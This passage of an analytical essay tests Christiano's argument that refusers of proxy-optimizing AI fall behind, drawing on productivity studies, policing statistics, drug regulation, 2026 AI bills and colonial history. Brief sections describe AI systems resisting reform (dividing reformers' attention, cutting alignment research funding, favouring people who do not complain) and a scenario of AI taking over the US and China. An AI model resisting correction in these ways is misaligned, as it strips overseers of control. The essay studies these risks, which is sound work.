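The firms that invested in AI grew by developing new products, as Ngo's emphasis on innovation would suggest, and did not become measurably more productive. This only partly helps a firm that refuses AI, because it may lose ground by keeping AI out of its research department even if nobody in its industry pursues a harmful proxy.

Adopting AI can also make a firm less productive at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that productivity at US manufacturers initially fell after adoption, by 1.33 percentage points in the simplest comparison and by far more once the researchers accounted for which firms choose to adopt. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster. A firm that waits therefore avoids some early mistakes, and the disadvantage of waiting becomes visible only after several years.

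The estimated gains from more recent AI are small. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. If that gain came only once, and adopters and refusers started out equal, refusers would still produce 49% of total output. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

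These studies compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. They provide little evidence about delegation, because a surveyed firm that uses AI may still have people check everything the AI produces. The Swedish payments company Klarna is a more relevant case, since it handed most of one department's work to AI and then brought some people back.

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched or beat people on the measures a manager would normally check. Customers rated it as highly as they rated people, and it resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

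In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person if they wanted to. It also kept its AI assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna decided that some customers valued human help enough to justify paying for it, which is how a refuser survives in Becker's model. The case is much stronger evidence for keeping people available than for going without AI.

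### Workers who decline the tools

Workers can be dismissed by an employer long before a market would close the firm. How much they lose by working without AI depends heavily on their skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little, so an expert who declined the assistant would have given up very little.

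Pay has responded even less. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. But by the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had not noticeably changed earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Up to then, Danish workers who ignored chatbots earned about as much as they would have if they had used them.

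In programming, the disadvantage of refusing AI seems to have grown quickly. In an early 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. A developer who refused AI then would have done better than colleagues who used it, probably without anyone noticing.

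When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, it had trouble finding developers who would work without them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Developers from the first study now appeared to finish about 18% faster with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. Because the missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, METR thought the true gain was likely larger.

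Some workers have reasons to avoid AI, or at least to hide that they use it. In four experiments with more than 4,400 people, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and that others did see AI users that way (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, 2025).

Managers can reverse that incentive. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI, that it would be part of their performance reviews, and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not tried the company's AI tools within a week and had no good reason. Those engineers lost their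 jobs for not trying the tools, whether or not that had made them less productive.

Such orders can come from fear as well as from results. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects, they said, had delivered the returns they expected. Alchian similarly wrote in 1950 that firms unsure of what causes success will copy whoever seems to be succeeding. If enough managers do this, a careful employee can lose a job over a competitive disadvantage that nobody has measured.

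## Whether politics rewards measured results and can bind every competitor

A police department won't close because of bad figures, but the people who run it can miss a promotion or lose their jobs. This political pressure can discourage them from refusing AI that optimizes a proxy. The government can also make it easier for a firm to refuse, by imposing the same limit on all its rivals so that the firm loses little by comparison.

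### Careers that depend on crime figures

In Clarke's 2020 example, a police chief keeps a biased algorithm for the sake of the crime figures. The chief could instead hire staff to think through questions of fairness, but a department with a limited budget and a crime target has little reason to pay for them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, wasn't sure that short-term incentives were to blame. If people were also biased, cost more and left the city with more crime, he didn't think it was obvious that anyone would choose them over the algorithm, even after careful thought. Clarke agreed that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice, but worried that using it would set a precedent for more capable systems that could do more harm.

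Some real police chiefs have dropped such tools and kept their careers. Andy Mills, the chief in Santa Cruz, California, suspended the predictive policing program PredPol in 2017. The city banned predictive policing in 2020, and Palm Springs hired Mills as its chief the following year. The Los Angeles police also dropped PredPol in 2020, citing cost. A chief would find it harder to give up a program that worked, and these departments may not have given up much. In 2023 the news site The Markup compared more than 23,000 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes police recorded there, and fewer than 1% matched.

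CompStat is a better test because it tied police careers to statistics for years. New York's police department introduced the system in 1994 to track crime and police activity. Precinct commanders regularly had to explain their figures to senior officers, and the figures influenced promotions. According to Clarke, CompStat at first made American cities much safer. Later it led to widespread under-reporting of crime, and officers who needed to look active targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. At one point New York's official figures showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%.

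The 40% figure is only an impression, but other evidence confirms that officers manipulated the statistics. John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed former captains and higher-ranking officers for research later described in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). More than 100 said that pressure to show a fall in crime every year had led supervisors and commanders to distort the statistics. Some described colleagues searching eBay to find lower prices for stolen goods, because a theft of $1,000 or less was usually a minor offence and stayed out of the headline figures.

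Officers who didn't produce the numbers their supervisors wanted could suffer for it. Adrian Schoolcraft, a patrolman in Brooklyn, received a poor evaluation for low activity and secretly recorded supervisors demanding more. In October 2009 police took him from his home to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days. An internal investigation later confirmed that his precinct had downgraded crimes or failed to record them, and in 2015 the city paid him $600,000 to settle a lawsuit.

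Still, much of the fall in crime was real. In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the police figures against independent records and found that homicides counted by health officials and car thefts reported to insurers had fallen by about as much. A commander who ignored CompStat might therefore have missed out on effective methods as well as a promotion. The case supports Christiano's premise that measured results determine who wins, at least inside a police department, but it does not show that the winners made the city less safe.

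### What voters notice

The pressure in CompStat came from senior officers, who saw the figures every week. Voters pay much less attention. Ngo doubted that voters examined politicians closely enough to force them to pass laws ruthlessly optimized for re-election, and said he would be happy if voters started scrutinizing laws at all. He also wished public opinion had any reasonable ability to change the police, the military or the bureaucracy. He thought most key institutions were almost invulnerable to over-optimization.

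Research on natural disasters supports him about voters' attention but is less reassuring about the result. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

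Almost half of the benefit therefore arrived soon enough to help the government that paid for it, so delay can't be the only reason voters ignored it. Healy and Malhotra suggest several others. Relief mostly consists of direct payments to people, while preparedness benefits everyone in an area. News media cover rescues more than drainage works. Voters also can't see how bad a flood would have been without the flood wall.

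A mayor who keeps human caseworkers in charge of welfare decisions has a similar difficulty. Residents can see that the waiting list is longer than in the next city, but not the bad decisions that a careful caseworker avoided. The comparison is imperfect, because disaster relief helps the people who receive it, while improving a bad proxy may help nobody. The electoral reward for relief was also small. Doubling relief payments raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point, which matters only in a close election. Inattentive voters thus leave officials a lot of slack, as Ngo thought, but officials gain little by using it for work that voters don't see.

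*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about preparedness. In its national surveys in 2021 and 2023, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures, which suggests that the survey answers were sincere.

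The two studies can both be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents learn what each candidate has done, and people voting on a ballot measure see the policy itself, but in a presidential election hardly anyone knows who paid for a levee. Politicians may add to the problem by misjudging the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research from 2022 in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. An official who refuses proxy-optimizing AI could therefore win support by explaining what the refusal prevents, although that case is hard to make when the adopters have better numbers to publish.

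### Why a common rule might not come

An official or firm that would lose by holding back alone can still support a rule that binds everyone. In the earlier payoff table, a large enough penalty on adoption would make refusal the better choice for both rivals. Christiano's argument therefore needs a reason why governments don't impose such a penalty. Clarke describes five ways society could get stuck with AI systems that pursue bad proxies.

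| Mechanism | How it works | What it means for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Those who don't use AI fall behind on profit or re-election | Holding back alone is costly |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Rivals stay free to adopt |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Support for a common rule is hard to build |
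| Dependency | Society can no longer function without the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them | Refusal becomes more expensive the longer others adopt |
| Opposition by the systems | AI resists changes that would lower its score | Even a joint refusal may fail if it comes late |

Only short-term incentives explain why a lone refuser loses, but regulatory capture and ambiguity explain why the government might not help. Clarke's example of capture is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to respond to its problems with user data and misinformation. Ambiguity makes lobbying easier because lobbyists can point to rising figures for health, income and reported life satisfaction.

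To explain dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will make the long-term future worse. People would try to modify the grid or discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. Society could come to depend on AI in a similar way. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would probably close most medical and law schools to save money. Even a hospital that had refused AI from the start would then run out of new doctors to hire.

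How AI systems might resist change depends on how general they are. In Clarke's example, a police AI that tries to minimize complaints before the end of the day would gain nothing from a long propaganda campaign, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide reformers' attention between issues, or cut funding for research on AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals.

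Shah thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect society to get stuck, and that the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. Neither main reason requires a competitor. A world government with no rivals could come to depend on AI and find that the AI resisted reform. If Shah is right, competition matters mostly at the beginning, when it pushes firms and governments to adopt AI. A common rule would be least disruptive then, but there would also be the least evidence that it was needed.

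Clarke was unsure whether faster progress in AI would make a timely response more likely. If harm appeared quickly, governments would be more likely to notice it but would have less time to act. On balance, he thought faster progress was perhaps worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

Ngo expected governments to act. He argued that people usually stop uses of a technology that harm them, and that a catastrophe like the one Christiano describes would be unprecedentedly harmful, so preventing it should attract unprecedented support. He pointed out that governments already regulate finance, healthcare and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms.

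Ngo's argument works better for healthcare than for education or finance. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every US state to judge its schools by test scores and penalize those that fell short. This rule applied to all schools and imposed the proxy, so a school that wanted to ignore test scores was worse off than before. In 2011, a state investigation found cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools it examined. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators let banks hold less capital against bonds with high credit ratings, including many mortgage bonds that later failed.

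### Proof that a medicine works

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. Good trials are slow and expensive, and a company that ran them could lose sales to one that relied on advertising and doctors' testimonials. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required every company to provide evidence from well-controlled studies before selling a new drug, so a careful company's rivals had to pay for trials too. The rule also covered foreign companies that wanted to sell in the United States.

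The law also applied to older drugs, and the results suggest that sales had been a poor guide to what patients needed. By 1984 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had dealt with 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962. It found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective. Some of the drugs that failed had sold very well, including Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics. After expert reviewers rejected Panalba, its maker, Upjohn, went to court to keep selling it and lost in 1970.

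Because this law applied to every company, each could be cautious without falling behind its competitors, but the caution still had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, although other economists attributed part of the decline to other causes. To the extent that Peltzman was right, some patients waited longer for useful medicines.

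Regulators also need something they can measure. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors took as a sign that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. A government-funded trial then followed patients for about ten months. Of the 755 who received one of these drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The approval rule spared careful companies from competing with rivals that ran no trials, but it also allowed approval based on a proxy instead of survival. A regulator of AI would face the same problem, probably with less agreement about which outcome corresponds to survival.

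### Three bills in Congress

Lawmakers have begun to write common rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July, Bullock judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the best federal proposal so far would do more harm than good as written, because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

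By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how far they would put cautious and careless developers on an equal footing.

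| Bill | Same for every developer it covers | Still up to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, and the possibility of a government block | How safe to be, because there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | How fast to develop models before seeking approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, testing before internal use or release, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | How fast to develop models, unless the regulator sets a limit |

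Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, a company that set itself a higher safety standard than its rivals would still bear the extra cost alone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original version, from July, also varied its requirements with the size of the developer. Such tiers spare small companies requirements they may not be able to afford, but give them an advantage if they take risks that larger companies are not allowed to take.

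Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do more for a company that wants to hold back a doubtful model, because a rival with an equally doubtful model shouldn't get approval either. But the Act requires a licence only for release, so a developer could still gain a lead by using an unreleased model in its own research. This matters more as AI does more of the work of building new models.

The SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would allow, but not require, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into building models. The Center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let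 it ban fully automated AI research. If it imposed such limits, domestic rivals could no longer speed ahead of a developer that slowed down for safety.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, companies would compete without most of its rules until the middle of 2028.

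The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organizations to verify safety. Capitol Releases published a statement on the July version of FRONTIER in which Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, supported this approach. He called AI "hard to measure" and wanted a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers could choose their own verifier, a lenient one might win more business, unless the government penalized verifiers for models that later caused harm. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by having the government do the testing.

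### Whether Congress will pass one

Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He argued that only legislation could require independent monitoring of all companies. The companies' requests are evidence against a simple story of regulatory capture, in which the firms that gain from AI oppose every limit. Companies facing a collective action problem have good reason to ask for a rule that also binds their rivals.

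AI companies may also want to write the rules themselves. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause insisted in a letter to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set the standards. The letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published in September, noted that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The industry's political spending is also growing, and Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms.

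Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer. The executive branch has moved faster. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releases. Some common limits can therefore exist without a new law, although a later president could drop them more easily.

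Public opinion favours restraint. In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In another September poll, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026).

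This is the kind of support Ngo expected, and it came long before the catastrophe he was discussing. Neither party has gained a political advantage from it. In Labow's report, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician could probably win votes by backing a common limit, but only if voters heard about it and believed it would work, as with disaster preparedness. President Trump has resisted a general slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

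### Rules for the users of AI

All three December bills focus on the companies that develop advanced AI. An earlier House draft from June did too, and it left most organizations that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Safer models would help a hospital or bank that uses them. But a rule about model releases would not remove the disadvantage of a hospital that keeps its doctors in charge while its competitors delegate to AI.

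Some rules do bind users of AI. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another licensed clinician makes the decision. Insurers may use AI to help with the decision but not to make it. An insurer that keeps clinicians in these decisions therefore no longer has to compete in California with one that replaces them.

Such a rule works only if reviewers pay attention to each case. In 2023, before California's law, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's law requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own medical history but sets no minimum time for doing so. An insurer whose reviewers take a few minutes per case therefore still has higher costs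 than one whose reviewers approve the software's recommendation at a glance.

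## States that hold back

No authority can order every country to limit AI the way California can order every insurer in the state to leave refusals of care to clinicians. A government that limits AI therefore has to expect that some of its rivals won't. Christiano predicted in 2019 that states that put on the brakes in this situation would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. But a country can lose ground economically without becoming easier to attack, and it can lose ground slowly, so the predictions about output, military strength and speed each need separate evidence.

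### How fast a cautious economy falls behind

Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and only one adopts proxy-optimizing AI. For the cautious country's economy to be half the size of the adopter's within ten years, taken here as falling behind rapidly, the adopter has to grow about 7 percentage points a year faster. China outgrew the United States by roughly that much between 1990 and 2010. With a gap of 3 points, the cautious country would take 23 years to fall to half the adopter's size.

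Estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), put the gain in the most exposed countries at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that growth would be about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30% a year, once AI can replace most human labour, but they thought nobody could yet be confident of this.

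| What the adopter gains | Refuser's economy after 10 years (adopter = 100) | Years until it is half the adopter's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% in total (Acemoglu's upper limit) | 99 | Never, if the gain stops there |
| 1.3 points a year (top of the OECD range) | 88 | More than 50 |
| 30% growth a year while the refuser grows 3% | 10 | 3 |

In the table, a cautious state gives up the whole gain, but few real policies would go that far. In *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would raise European productivity by about 1% over five years, and that partial restraint, through rules on safety, privacy and professional work, could reduce that gain by more than 30%. Europe would then give up about 0.3% of its output, roughly what its economy adds in a typical quarter.

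The low estimates mostly reflect what AI could do up to about 2024, so they are probably too low for the coming decade. Even so, "rapidly" would be accurate only if the gap were several times the top of the OECD range. Christiano did expect growth of that kind. In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, he wrote that all bets were off if people "just try to sit tight" while an AI economy they can't understand explodes around them. A reader who expects ordinary growth should drop "rapidly" and keep only the prediction that cautious states will lose some ground.

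### What a smaller economy can defend

A country with half its rival's output can match the rival's military spending by devoting twice the share of its output to the military. The Soviet Union did something like this for decades. American intelligence estimated that it spent about 15% of its output on its military in the 1980s, while the United States spent about 6%.

If the adopter spends 3% of its output on defence, a refuser whose economy is 88% as large can match it by spending 3.4%. A refuser with a tenth of the adopter's output would have to spend 30%, not far below the share Ukraine spent in 2024 while fighting for its survival. So a cautious state can afford to keep up for a long time if growth is ordinary, but for less than ten years if growth is explosive.

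Money matters less if a few inventions decide wars. Ngo thought military advantage would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies, which a state could develop without changing the rest of society. A government could then build AI for missile defence and still leave its courts and schools to people. But Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, not those that led in a single new industry. If AI works the same way, a state can't confine it to the army and expect to stay strong. The spread took decades in Ding's cases, though, so his argument supports Christiano's claim that a state refusing AI would "fall behind" better than his claim that this would happen "rapidly".

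Ngo was also unsure how much states feared falling behind. He wrote that the United States didn't seem very concerned about China, and that many people would want to slow things down if the world were changing at a bewildering pace. Christiano replied that falling behind China was quite high among the concerns of US policy-makers, especially in the defence establishment. Later events support Christiano. In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and President Trump has since cited China as a reason not to slow AI down. But this fear doesn't show that a cautious state would lose much. Governments act on what they expect to lose, so fear can prevent restraint even where restraint would do little harm to their interests.

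Ngo argued that even a new cold war would give governments good reason to supervise markets and stop companies from wasting people's time and attention, because each would want its economy to grow faster than its enemy's. There is some precedent for this. The United States halted civilian car production in 1942 to make weapons, and in 2021 China limited children to about three hours of online games a week. But governments at war can also chase bad proxies. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to inflate the count.

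### What happens to states that lag

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic argument for why states can't ignore their rivals. Nobody protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself, and those that do it badly expose themselves to danger. Fearing this, states copy the most successful among them, particularly their weapons.

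States don't copy every military innovation. Most navies never built aircraft carriers after the Second World War, although carriers had dominated the fighting in the Pacific. Michael Horowitz explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that many countries lacked the money or organization to adopt such an innovation, and could turn to allies or other weapons instead.

Waltz himself pointed out that states die much less often than firms. He listed several of each and said he would bet on the states, perhaps even Uganda, to be around in 100 years. One of the states he listed, the Soviet Union, broke up 12 years later, after falling far behind the West economically. But no enemy had conquered it, and it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

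Tanisha Fazal studied the danger of conquest in *State Death* (2007). She counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about three-quarters of them violently. States between two rivals were in particular danger, so location mattered as well as strength. After 1945, violent deaths almost stopped. The clearest exceptions are South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and lost within seven months. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported.

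North Korea shows how far a state can fall behind and still survive. Around 1970, its people were about as rich as South Koreans. By 2023, its national income was a sixtieth of the South's, according to South Korea's central bank. It has kept its independence through a huge army, Chinese support and, more recently, nuclear weapons. Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a country able to retaliate after a nuclear attack doesn't need to match its enemy weapon for weapon. AI could weaken that protection if it could find hidden submarines or missile launchers.

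A state that lags can lose a great deal without disappearing. Fazal found that powerful countries increasingly replaced other countries' governments instead of annexing their territory. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman showed that attempts to take whole countries had become rare, while seizures of small pieces of territory continued. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Fazal to ask whether conquest was returning. "Fall behind" can therefore mean worse terms in every dispute, dependence on an ally, lost territory or a government that another country chose, but the record since 1945 gives little reason to read it as elimination.

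That record may be a poor guide to Christiano's story, because the norm against conquest depends on powerful states whose leaders still decide what their armies do. In the story, those states are the most likely to have handed such decisions to AI. Carl Shulman, commenting under Christiano's post, could nevertheless imagine a lasting patchwork in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control. But Japan still relies on AI in this scenario, and it survives because it solves alignment in time.

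### Tribes without muskets

Clarke offers the colonization of New Zealand as a precedent for the loss of control in Christiano's story. Māori tribes that acquired guns devastated those that had none, so each tribe had a strong reason to trade with the British. But the trade also helped the British gain the influence they later used to take control of the country.

A few muskets made little difference at first. In about 1807, warriors of the Ngāti Whātua tribe ambushed a party from Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe that had some guns, and killed many of its men before they could reload. One survivor, Hongi Hika, sailed to England in 1820 and came home the next year with several hundred muskets, most of them acquired in Sydney. Over the next few years, he led expeditions that destroyed fortified villages across the northern half of the North Island. Ron Crosby's *The Musket Wars* (1999) estimates that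 the fighting of this period killed about 20,000 people, perhaps a fifth of all Māori. Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* (2003) that older disputes over status and revenge caused the wars and muskets only made them deadlier.

New Zealand's Musket Wars are the best historical match for "rapidly fall behind militarily", because a gap of a year or two could destroy a tribe. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because most of the victims hadn't turned muskets down. These tribes lived far from the harbours where European ships traded, and they bought guns as soon as they could, often with dressed flax. By the mid-1830s most tribes had muskets and forts that could withstand them, and large expeditions were no longer worthwhile. The tribes that caught up survived, much as Waltz would predict.

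The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, deliberately kept a law against killing that their ancestors had made centuries earlier. In 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns and began to take the land. Michael King's *Moriori* (1989) describes a council at which younger men wanted to fight but the elders insisted on keeping the law. The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori, roughly one in six, and enslaved the rest. By 1862, only 101 Moriori were left. Giving up fighting altogether goes far beyond giving up one technology, but their fate shows what can happen to a people that disarms where no ally or law protects it.

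Guns did not protect Māori from losing land to the British. Clarke notes that in 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The sellers, Ngāi Tahu, had armed themselves in the 1830s and driven back an invader from the north. After defeating the rival they could see, they lost most of their land to a buyer with far more settlers, money and lawyers. This is the closer parallel for Clarke's purpose, because adopting guns saved each tribe from its neighbours while the supplier of the guns grew stronger.

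### Foragers beside farmers

Clarke also takes the spread of farming as a precedent, because it may have made people less healthy but let them raise more children. He quotes the economist Samuel Bowles, who wrote in 2011 that farming societies used their greater political and military power to eliminate and displace foragers. In the same paper, *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles estimated that the first farmers probably got no more food for an hour's work than foragers did. Farming could therefore displace foraging without making individual farmers better off, which resembles Christiano's claim that a society can outcompete its rivals while its members lose what they value.

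The process was extremely slow, though. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013), Ruth Bollongino and colleagues studied bones from a German cave and found that people who lived by fishing and foraging had survived near farmers for about 2,000 years after farming reached the region. Over such a period, a tiny difference in growth is enough to explain an eventual loss. If two populations start out equal and their annual growth rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the slower-growing one makes up only 12% of the total after 2,000 years.

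Elsewhere the change came faster once farmers arrived. Selina Brace and colleagues, in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (2019), found that farmers who came from the continent around 4000 BC largely replaced Britain's foragers. Those foragers had no recognized borders and no trade agreements through which they could have shared the farmers' gains, whereas a modern state that limits AI can buy goods from countries that don't.

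### A weapon and a crop that states gave up

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country had developed them since the Second World War and had stocks ready to use. Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that officials doubted the weapons' military value because the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to build cheap weapons of mass destruction.

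The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Yet the United States did not fall behind in any way that mattered, and the Soviet Union collapsed with no visible gain from its secret weapons. One state can therefore hold back alone for decades, even against a rival that cheats, if it has another way to defend itself. The case is weaker evidence about technologies that generals want. Nixon's advisers thought the country could do without biological weapons, and hardly anyone in the Pentagon thinks that about AI.

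Europe's limits on genetically modified crops are an economic example. The EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 its members have been able to ban growing approved ones, which most have done. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) and found that these crops had raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. European farmers may have given up real money, but farming produces only a little over 1% of the EU's output, so a 22% gain across all of it would be a one-time increase of about 0.3% in that output.

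Europe also never completely refused genetically modified crops. It imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed, so its meat producers share in the lower costs. Pressure to give in came from trading partners as much as from markets. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants, partly to make European farming more competitive.

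A state that reserves prison sentences or asylum decisions for people can still use AI everywhere else, and courts account for a small part of the economy. Suppose the reserved decisions make up 5% of output and AI would have made that work 30% more productive. The state gives up 1.5% of its output, a noticeable loss but not enough to make a country collapse. The loss would be larger if AI could do nearly everything and people became the bottleneck in every process that needs their approval.

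### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block lasted until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used it as a natural experiment. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in the other three countries, using the four working days before the block began and the four after.

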